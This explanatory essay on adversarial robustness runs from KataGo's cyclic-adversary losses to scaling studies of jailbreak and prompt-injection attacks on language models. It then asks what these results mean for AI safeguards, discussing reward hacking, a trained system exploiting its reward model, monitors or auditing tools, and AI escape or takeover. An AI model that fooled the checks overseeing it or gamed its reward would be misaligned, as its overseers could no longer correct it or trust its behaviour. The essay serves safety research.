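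The early network probably didn't understand the danger, since the adversary still won a fair number of games. The same adversary had beaten it easily earlier in training, with shorter traps. The early network had different weaknesses from the later ones, and its clumsy caution happened to help against one attack. This explanation is based on the expert's reading of about five games against each network at each stage, not on a controlled test, but it suggests that a player can lose a useful habit as it learns to play more efficiently.

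### Does size protect language models?

Language models, which are trained to predict text, allow a broader test because developers release them in many sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models across three orders of magnitude in size. The team included Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, who had worked on the Go attacks.

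The researchers used ten models from the Pythia family, with roughly 8 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models on simple yes-or-no tasks, with 20,000 examples for each, because such tasks make it clear whether an attack has worked.

Automated attacks then searched for a short string of text that changed the model's answer when added to the input. The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model had handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise a model that was bad at the task would look easy to attack.

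| Task | What the model decides | Effect of greater size on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | Pythia: attack success fell from almost 100% to under 20%; Qwen2.5: some gain |
| Spam | whether an email is spam | Pythia: unreliable; Qwen2.5: none |
| WordLength | whether one word is longer than another | Pythia: none |
| StrongREJECT | whether to refuse a harmful request | Qwen2.5: steady gain |

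On the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about 50 times smaller. The StrongREJECT result looks like the exception, but those models had already received safety training to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers think the larger ones learned more from it. If so, the result supports the claim that capability improves defences, but it is weak evidence about the effect of capability alone.

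Greater size also brought little extra capability at the task in this study. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model classified 98 per cent of the spam examples correctly and the largest 99 per cent. The study therefore shows what happens when a model has far more capacity than a task needs, whereas in Go the stronger networks were better at the task being attacked.

Other comparisons of language models also give mixed results. A 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, cited by Howe and colleagues, found that larger models were somewhat harder for people to attack, but it covered only three sizes. A 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, cited by OpenAI researchers, found that models trained with more compute were less robust to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Models differ in more than size, including in their safety training, so a correlation like this can't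 show what caused the difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much compute an attacker needs, found that larger models weren't consistently more robust and that the benefit of scale differed between types of attack.

### Do defences work better on larger models?

In a second set of experiments, Howe and colleagues trained the models against the attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. The attacks adapted to the model in every round, much as the adversaries did in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds with KataGo.

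On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the success rate of the attack it used from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. More rounds cut it to below 5 per cent for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. But each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Models that started with an advantage kept it, but the training didn't increase it.

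Size had a clearer benefit when the attack changed after training. The researchers had trained the models on strings placed at the end of the input, and then tested what happened when the attack put them somewhere else:

- With the string 90 per cent of the way through the input, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
- With the string at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. The researchers ran this test only once for each model because it took so much compute.

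Training protected models of all sizes against new attacks that were weaker than the one they trained on. When the training attack was weak and the test attack was strong, small models gained more than large ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. A larger model can therefore apply what it has learned to somewhat different attacks, but it still fails when the attack differs too much.

Wang and colleagues made a smaller comparison of the same kind, following three KataGo network designs, with 18, 40 and 60 blocks, as they trained on ring positions. All three improved against the original adversary at about the same rate for a given amount of training data. The 60-block network didn't need fewer examples than the 40-block one to learn the defence, although the language-model results might suggest it would. These networks cover a much narrower range of sizes than the Pythia models, so a modest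 advantage for larger networks could be hard to see.

Image recognition provides stronger evidence that scale helps when developers also train against attacks. The AdvXL project (2024), described in OpenAI's research, increased both the size of an image classifier and the amount of adversarial training, and improved accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points over earlier work. Its best model, with about a billion parameters and five billion training examples, classified 71 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 83.9 per cent of ordinary ones. The attack could change each pixel only slightly, so the 71 per cent figure doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

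### Who gains more from extra compute?

A larger system usually takes more computation to attack because the attacker has to run it. Running the 2022 KataGo network once takes about 48 times as much computation as running the early network, so an attacker who plays the same number of training games against both uses far more computation to generate the 2022 network's moves. Howe and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where larger models always took more computation to attack.

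Larger models usually take more compute to attack, but that alone doesn't show much, because they also take more compute to train. The researchers therefore divided the attacker's compute by the compute used to train the model. This ratio was still usually higher for larger models, but not for every task and attack. The results also varied by model family. Larger Pythia models took more attempts to break than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

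The original cyclic adversary learned to beat the early network first, then the 2022 network without search, and only much later the 2022 network with 4,096 visits. The researchers chose to train it against opponents in order of strength, so this sequence doesn't clearly show that stronger systems take more training to exploit. A fairer test would be to train separate adversaries from scratch against a series of KataGo networks and compare how much training each one needed, but nobody has done this.

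Attack compute had a more regular effect than model size, which didn't reliably make models safer. Across the language models, attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, whether or not the model had been trained against attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* also describes this effect as predictable.

Howe and colleagues then asked what happens when both sides spend more. For each size of Pythia model on the spam task, they fitted a line that relates the compute spent on adversarial training, *D*, to the compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2 per cent of inputs, *A*. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which is equivalent to

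$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

If the slope *s* equals 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. At every model size *s* was below 1, so the attacker could keep up with a smaller proportional increase in compute. For example, if *s* were 0.6 (an invented figure), a defender that used 1,024 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 64 times as much. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

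The other number, *k*, favours the defender, because the whole line moved upwards as models grew. The researchers point out that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more resources than defending it. No model in the study had reached that point. The forecast also depends on attackers not finding more efficient methods and defenders keeping up adversarial training as their models grow.

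A stronger system often takes more compute to attack, but at any one size, extra compute helps the attacker more than the defender. Adversarial training also raises the compute an attack needs, as it did for KataGo. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that an adversary would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90 per cent of its games against the May 2023 network, whereas 1,206 GPU-days had been enough to win 94 per cent against the undefended 2022 network.

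### Does extra reasoning make a model more robust?

A developer can also give a model more compute when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final response, and longer reasoning generally improves their performance. This resembles KataGo's search, which uses extra compute on a decision without changing the network.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning makes a model harder to exploit. They increased the amount of reasoning done by two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks or telling them that an attack was coming.

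In one group of tests, a model solved arithmetic problems whose input contained text planted to make it give a wrong answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose at first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to do what the attacker wants. Extra reasoning also cut attack success to zero in most settings when the model read web pages containing planted instructions.

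The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The testers didn't know which level they were facing. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
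| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the middle three levels were almost the same. A person who needs 23 attempts can still break the model in an afternoon. Prompts copied from other levels also worked less often as reasoning increased, though with 80 prompts per level, the small differences among the top three could be chance.

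Extra reasoning did little to stop models from giving out harmful information when an automated attacker could rephrase its requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the task, since an attacker can remove the harmful purpose from a request and ask for general information that the model's rules permit. Some of the attacker's successes may therefore not be failures by OpenAI's own standards. But an attacker could still find the information useful, and a model doesn't learn what an unclear rule prohibits by reasoning longer.

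Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. (The lead author is Tong Wu of Princeton, not KataGo's David Wu.) They noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it increased the reasoning. They stopped each model's reasoning at a set length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and prompted the model to continue if it finished early.

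With more reasoning, the QwQ-32B model ignored planted instructions about 75 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent, and protected a secret in its instructions about 80 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent. The prompts had told the models to ignore planted instructions, and the researchers think longer reasoning helped the models do so. The Qwen3-8B model's robustness to harmful requests stayed at about 70 per cent however long it reasoned.

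The trend reversed when the researchers looked for unsafe text only in the reasoning and ignored the final answer. Suppose each token has at least a small chance *p* of revealing a secret or containing something else that an attacker wants. The chance that this happens at least once in *L* tokens is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

If *p* is one in ten thousand (an invented figure), the chance is about 1 per cent after 100 tokens and 80 per cent after 16,000. The experiments showed the same trend. For a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek R1 and Qwen, the share of reasoning free of planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as the token limit rose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always cause harm, because an attacker may care only about the final answer. It matters more when the attacker can read the reasoning and wants a secret from it,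 or when a model uses tools while it reasons.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute for reasoning at answering time adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. The paper proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble something in the model's training data. If so, a small amount of training on attacked data should make later reasoning more useful.

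KataGo's results partly fit this idea. At 4,096 visits, search did little to protect the undefended 2022 network from the original adversary, but it nearly stopped two of the attacks on the network produced by nine rounds of adversarial training. But the ninth adversary still won most of its games at that number of visits. Nobody has run the same attack on both networks to compare how much search helps each.

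### Where Go and language models agree

Both sets of experiments are evidence against the claim that capability alone brings robustness. Later KataGo networks stopped losing to random moves but kept losing to trained adversaries, and larger language models were more robust on some tasks and less robust on others. In both, a stronger system often looks safer when researchers test it with a simple or outdated attack, but the difference shrinks or disappears when the attacker trains against that system.

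When trained to resist attacks, larger language models needed fewer attacked examples and coped better with small changes in the attack, but larger KataGo networks showed no such advantage. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo had to learn each variation of the ring almost from scratch. These results don't necessarily conflict, because moving a string of text slightly may be a smaller change than a new arrangement of stones.

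The compute needed for an attack also means something different for language models and Go programs. In Howe and colleagues' study, an attack on a language model searches for text that works on one input. On the spam task, before adversarial training, an attack using about a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded half the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the original cyclic adversary took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. Once trained, however, the adversary could win game after game with little further compute, and people could copy its strategy. The compute needed to find the first attack is therefore a poor guide to how safe a system will be afterwards.

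The rules of Go also determine who has won, so search always has a clear target. Language models get similar benefits from reasoning when their instructions are clear, as in the arithmetic tests, but not when people would disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules.

Researchers have tested programs for chess and other games much less. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest training adversaries against strong programs for other games. The cyclic attack can't work in chess, which has no liberties or rings to miscount, but the training method could. AlphaZero's method also produced strong chess programs. Training adversaries against weaker and stronger versions of one of them would show whether the pattern in KataGo is peculiar to Go.

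## What does the Go result imply for AI safeguards?

Developers use AI systems to catch or prevent bad behaviour by other AI systems. A filter blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot, a monitor flags suspicious actions, and a reward model helps train the chatbot by scoring its answers. Most of these safeguards learn their task from examples, so they may have blind spots like KataGo's trouble with rings.

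In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. He worries more about the main system exploiting a helper than about an outsider tricking a chatbot, though that can also do harm. An exploited helper would approve bad behaviour, and training could then produce a capable system with the wrong goals.

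Together with the later Go results, the argument has four premises:

1. Many safeguards are learned systems.
2. People and training processes search for inputs that a safeguard misjudges, much as the adversary searched for positions that KataGo misjudged.
3. Go was a favourable case for robustness, and KataGo still lost to newly trained adversaries after every defence.
4. A safeguard with a harder job is unlikely to become robust just because it is more capable.

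If all four hold, developers shouldn't assume that good average performance makes a safeguard secure. Tseng and colleagues similarly conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended uses than in Go. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave sees little prospect of fixing chatbot jailbreaks soon if researchers can't fix the problem in Go.

### How training can play the part of the adversary

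Someone trying to get past a filter is plainly an attacker. A training process can have the same effect without anyone intending an attack. Reward models show how:

1. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
2. The reward model trains to predict their choices.
3. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

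The third step favours whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gleave notes that reward models for language models still give high scores to some gibberish. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that keeps the main model's writing close to what it was before this training.

Even very rare errors matter when training can find and exploit them. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one answer in a million. Someone who checks 1,000 random answers has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no such error. A training process that scores ten million answers would encounter about ten, and would then make similar answers more common. KataGo's errors were also rare in ordinary games, but the adversary steered nearly every game towards one.

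The pressure on a helper depends on how developers use it. Gleave rated several approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scores from a reward model | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge work too complex for them to check | medium | high | high |
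| Imitation learning, where the main system copies examples of good behaviour | medium | low | low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, where a model consults copies of itself and a new model learns from the result | high | low | medium |
| Auditing, where a tool tests or inspects the main system | low | medium | low to medium |

These ratings are his judgement, not measurements, but the reasoning is clear. The incentive is strongest when training directly maximises the helper's score. Imitation removes most of that incentive but limits the main system to roughly human performance.

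An auditing tool seems safer, because the main system gets no reward for fooling it and can't practise against it. But a company is unlikely to throw away an expensive model that fails one check. It would probably adjust the training and test again, and after several rounds the model might pass because the tool missed the problem. In Go, a few games of trial and error were enough for Pelrine to adapt the cyclic attack to Leela Zero.

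Training a system to pass a check also makes passing it less informative. Gleave cites a 2017 study of image classifiers trained on slightly altered images. The usual attacks no longer worked on these classifiers, but attacks developed on a different network still did, because the training had partly hidden the weakness from the usual attacks.

The premise about learned systems doesn't apply to every safeguard. A rule that stops a model from connecting to the internet isn't learned, so the Go result isn't evidence about how reliable it is. Such a rule can still contain programming errors.

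### Was Go really a favourable case?

If Go was an easy setting for robustness, KataGo's failure there is a reason to expect trouble in harder ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest it was easy because KataGo is far stronger than people, the choice of legal moves is narrow, and playing well doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attack. Gleave adds that a Go program's whole purpose is to beat opponents, whereas for most systems resisting attack is only one aim among many. He also expected search to make KataGo harder to exploit than a network alone.

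Image classifiers lack some of these advantages. In 2023 the best undefended classifier correctly labelled 91 per cent of the images in a standard test. DensePure, a leading defence with a mathematical guarantee, scored 84 per cent on unaltered images, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. Its score fell to 77.8 per cent when an attacker could make tiny changes to the images, and to 54.6 per cent when the changes could be three times as large, though still invisible to people.

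Gleave calls this loss of ordinary performance a "robustness tax". A filter could face something similar if catching more attacks also means blocking more harmless requests. There is some tax in Go too. A perfect player would be robust without losing any ordinary performance, but no real network is perfect, and the one from nine rounds of adversarial training lost about two-thirds of its games to the undefended network.

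Other features of the Go experiments made robustness harder to achieve:

- **KataGo's opponent in training was itself.** Go is an adversarial game, but a copy with the same blind spot can't expose it. A developer can train a safeguard against many kinds of attacker from the start.
- **The network was small.** Gwern, a writer who commented on Gleave and colleagues' account of the attack, suggested that Go networks may be about a thousand times too small to lose most of their weaknesses. He called this a back-of-the-envelope speculation, and it assumes that Go is about as hard as image recognition. Many language models are far larger than KataGo, but size alone hasn't reliably protected them.
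- **One mistake could decide the game.** Losing a large ring usually cost KataGo everything, whereas many errors by a safeguard are tolerable.

Gleave imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash, but wrongly gives +3 for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. This error is tolerable because an attacker could waste the passenger's time but couldn't make a crash worthwhile. A safeguard that only has to prevent disasters may therefore have an easier job than KataGo. But its job may be harder than KataGo's when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, such as an AI system escaping the closed environment meant to contain it.

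How much the Go result should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected. Gleave recalls that about half the people who commented on the project beforehand thought he was extremely unlikely to find a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. He thought they probably existed but didn't know how hard they would be to find. His team considered cancelling the training run a few days before the adversary began to win. He came away thinking scale improves robustness less than he had believed.

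The flaw in the Go programs was hard to find even with a great deal of computing, which favours defenders. But once the adversary had found it, a person could learn the trick and use it without a computer, which favours attackers.

### What an attacker has outside Go

The researchers kept KataGo fixed, ran it as often as they liked and faced no penalty for losing. Even the adversary behind the simple pass attack played about 92,000 training games. Someone who sent a commercial filter 92,000 failed requests would have a good chance of losing their account, and the company could use those requests to improve the filter.

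Limits on attempts matter most when an attack rarely works. The original cyclic adversary beat ELF OpenGo, which it had never trained against, in 3.5 per cent of games. If an attack on a safeguard succeeded that often, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.035)^n$$

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10 per cent after three attempts, 51 per cent after 20 and 97 per cent after 100. Blocking an account after three suspicious requests would make this attack much less useful, but an attacker with many accounts could avoid the limit.

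The limit also works only if someone notices the attempts. Gwern doubted that a company could spot one attacker among the enormous number of requests a popular model handles. The same problem would affect a safeguard that keeps learning from attacks, one of the untried remedies for KataGo.

An attacker can avoid detection by practising on a private copy if the developer has published the weights, as with KataGo. A secret safeguard gives less protection if it resembles a public one, since the cyclic attack carried over from KataGo to the closed program FineArt. One reader commenting on Gleave and colleagues' account concluded that nobody should give an adversary a simulator to train against.

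#### Several safeguards instead of one

Developers can also combine safeguards. Suppose an attack has to pass three checks, and each misses 5 per cent of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, only one attack in 8,000 gets through. If all three checks have the same blind spot, one in 20 gets through, and the extra layers add nothing. (These figures are invented.)

The Go result suggests that separately built safeguards can share a weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo came from separate projects, yet all misjudged groups of stones that form a ring. Gleave therefore recommends combining checks that work in different ways, such as adversarial testing and tools that inspect a model's internal workings. He also points out that attacks often carry over between models and that an attacker can combine several attacks into one. Even then, one check that still works can alert developers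 to a problem.

He compares this approach, which he calls fault-tolerant alignment, to limiting a computer program's privileges. A security team that can't remove every bug can still restrict what a compromised program is able to do. Developers could likewise run an AI system in isolation and prevent it from querying the tools that will check it.

#### A larger space of attacks

In other ways, safeguarding a chatbot is harder than defending KataGo. A Go attacker chooses among at most 361 points or passes. A chatbot's filter has to handle any text in any language, including requests whose purpose is disguised or spread over several messages. A rule that works on familiar wording may fail on a paraphrase, much as KataGo's defences failed on new arrangements of rings.

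Defences also tend to look better in their designers' tests than they turn out to be. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes a defence for image classifiers from a leading computer security conference. Attacks normally change an image in the direction that increases the classifier's error, but with this defence such changes made the classifier more accurate. The speaker reversed the direction by changing one character in the code. Accuracy was 92 per cent on ordinary images but fell to 5 per cent under this attack.

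Language-model defences have had similar trouble. In 2025 researchers tested published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed.

A deployed safeguard can be updated, and Go shows that blocking a known attack is usually easy. But the delay before the update still matters. The KataGo network that resisted the original adversary had trained on rings for five months. A company can probably respond faster, but people can copy a published attack very quickly, and some attackers need to succeed only once.

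### Can people correct an exploited safeguard?

Limiting access to a reward model does little to protect it when the attacker is the system being trained. Developers can disconnect that system from the outside world, but the reward model has to score its answers for the training to work. Whether this is dangerous depends largely on whether people can spot the reward model's errors and correct it in time.

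A commenter under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* thought they usually can. On this view, a reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model is currently giving, not about every possible answer, and people can keep supplying new judgements as those answers change. If the main model finds an exploit, people mark the bad answers down and training continues. Poor robustness means that developers need more human feedback, and companies already have good commercial reasons to reduce that expense.

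Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary training with human feedback. If the corrections never caught up, he wrote in reply to a commenter named Ryan under Gleave and colleagues' account, the main model would move from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not dangerous. They still disagreed about more advanced systems, where Gleave had three concerns:

- **Too little feedback.** Current training mostly draws out abilities that a language model already has. Teaching it to do something better than any person could take far more training, and people might not be able to supply enough judgements to keep up.
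- **Answers nobody can judge.** Human correction stops working when the task is too complex for people to recognise a bad answer. Scalable oversight is meant for such tasks, but it relies on AI helpers that the main system may also be able to exploit.
- **Lasting effects.** Rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might strengthen a part of the model that works against its developers. Later training could remove that part or teach it to hide better.

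In this 2023 exchange, the commenter doubted that hacking a reward model would dangerously affect what the main model learns, and expected lower quality instead. Neither side had an experiment that settled the question.

The Go experiments partly support each position. KataGo improved quickly once its training games included rings, because the rules of Go always determine who won. A safeguard for work that people can check might improve in the same way. But no comparable rule exposes a hidden flaw in a plausible research plan, and errors are even harder to correct if overseers can't easily tell what the model is doing.

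Gleave proposes a training method that relies less on the reward model. Developers would train the main model for a while, collect people's judgements of the results and use them to correct the reward model. They would then return the main model to its earlier state and repeat the training with the corrected scores. The main model would keep its progress only after people approved it, so it would not retain any exploit they caught.

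This method only requires that a reward model not be fooled twice by the same attack, which adversarial training roughly achieved for KataGo. The model doesn't have to resist every new attack, which KataGo never did. The method would use more computation and human feedback, and it still depends on people recognising the exploit.

### Might capable systems become robust later?

The premise about future safeguards is the least certain, because it extends the results to systems that nobody has built. In 2023, Gleave estimated a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy), a 45 per cent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. By "solve" he meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller failures could remain.

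The history of cryptography gives some reason for hope. For decades, people kept breaking new ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has so far withstood intense study. AI systems could become robust in a similar way if there are defences that are hard to find but nearly impossible to break once found. More money and AI research assistance would speed up the search for them, but would also help attackers.

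If a solution came late, developers would have to train the first very powerful systems using helpers that were still exploitable, and a helper's mistakes could affect the goals of the system it trained. Gleave therefore prefers training methods that tolerate flawed helpers, although he still supports work on making helpers robust.

His odds are one researcher's judgement, and the Go result can't confirm them. The result is evidence against assuming that the problem will disappear without specific work. It is weaker evidence that the problem is permanent, because the researchers tried only a few defences and several promising ones remain untested.

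### Could blind spots protect people?

The Go result may also be a reason for hope. If very capable systems keep blind spots, people or weaker AI systems might be able to defeat a dangerous one. A novice-level program beat KataGo, so a large advantage in ability doesn't guarantee victory.

A commenter on Gleave's essay described adversarial examples as a weapon people could use against AI systems. For instance, testers might use a jailbreak to make a system admit that it had secretly broken into a company's server. The commenter also suggested that armies might design camouflage to confuse enemy vision systems, but didn't expect such tricks to give strong protection and guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

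Gleave agreed that weaknesses in a main system could sometimes be useful, even though weaknesses in its helpers are not. Developers could use them to detect deception early. But criminals or hostile AI systems could also exploit an ordinary weakness. Gleave suggested that developers might plant a secret weakness that others would find extremely hard to discover.

Gwern took nearly the opposite view of who benefits. The researchers beat KataGo because it stayed the same while they ran a long and expensive search. A company's approved model may also stay the same for months, which gives attackers time to study it. A rogue AI system wouldn't give its opponents a copy to practise on, and it might keep training larger versions of itself. In his view, known and trusted systems would therefore be more exposed to such attacks than dangerous ones.

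Perhaps people could find such a weakness without a copy of the system. Another commenter estimated that 100 good Go players testing 1,000 ideas, at about a week per idea, would have found the cyclic attack within ten weeks. Gwern replied that many players had used open Go programs for about six years without finding it, although some of them would have liked a way to beat the programs. He added that automated searches often find software bugs that human reviewers have missed for years. The players' failure to find the attack supports his view, though nobody had organised a search like the one the commenter imagined.

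The hopeful reading therefore assumes that defenders have access to the dangerous system or a very similar one, enough time to search, and a weakness they can exploit outside a laboratory. It also assumes that the system doesn't fix the weakness first. As another commenter on Gleave's essay observed, a system that has already taken control is no longer exploitable in any useful sense.

Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Scientific American that the result might "superficially" suggest people will keep important advantages over AI for some time. He thought the more important lesson was that people don't fully understand the AI systems they build.

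The assumptions are most realistic before a system is released. Its developer has a frozen copy, can run it as often as needed and loses little when an attack fails, as the researchers did with KataGo. The developer can then use a blind spot to test how the system behaves when someone tries to expose it. Gleave thinks this opportunity could be brief, because a system advanced enough to be dangerous may soon be able to repair its own weaknesses.
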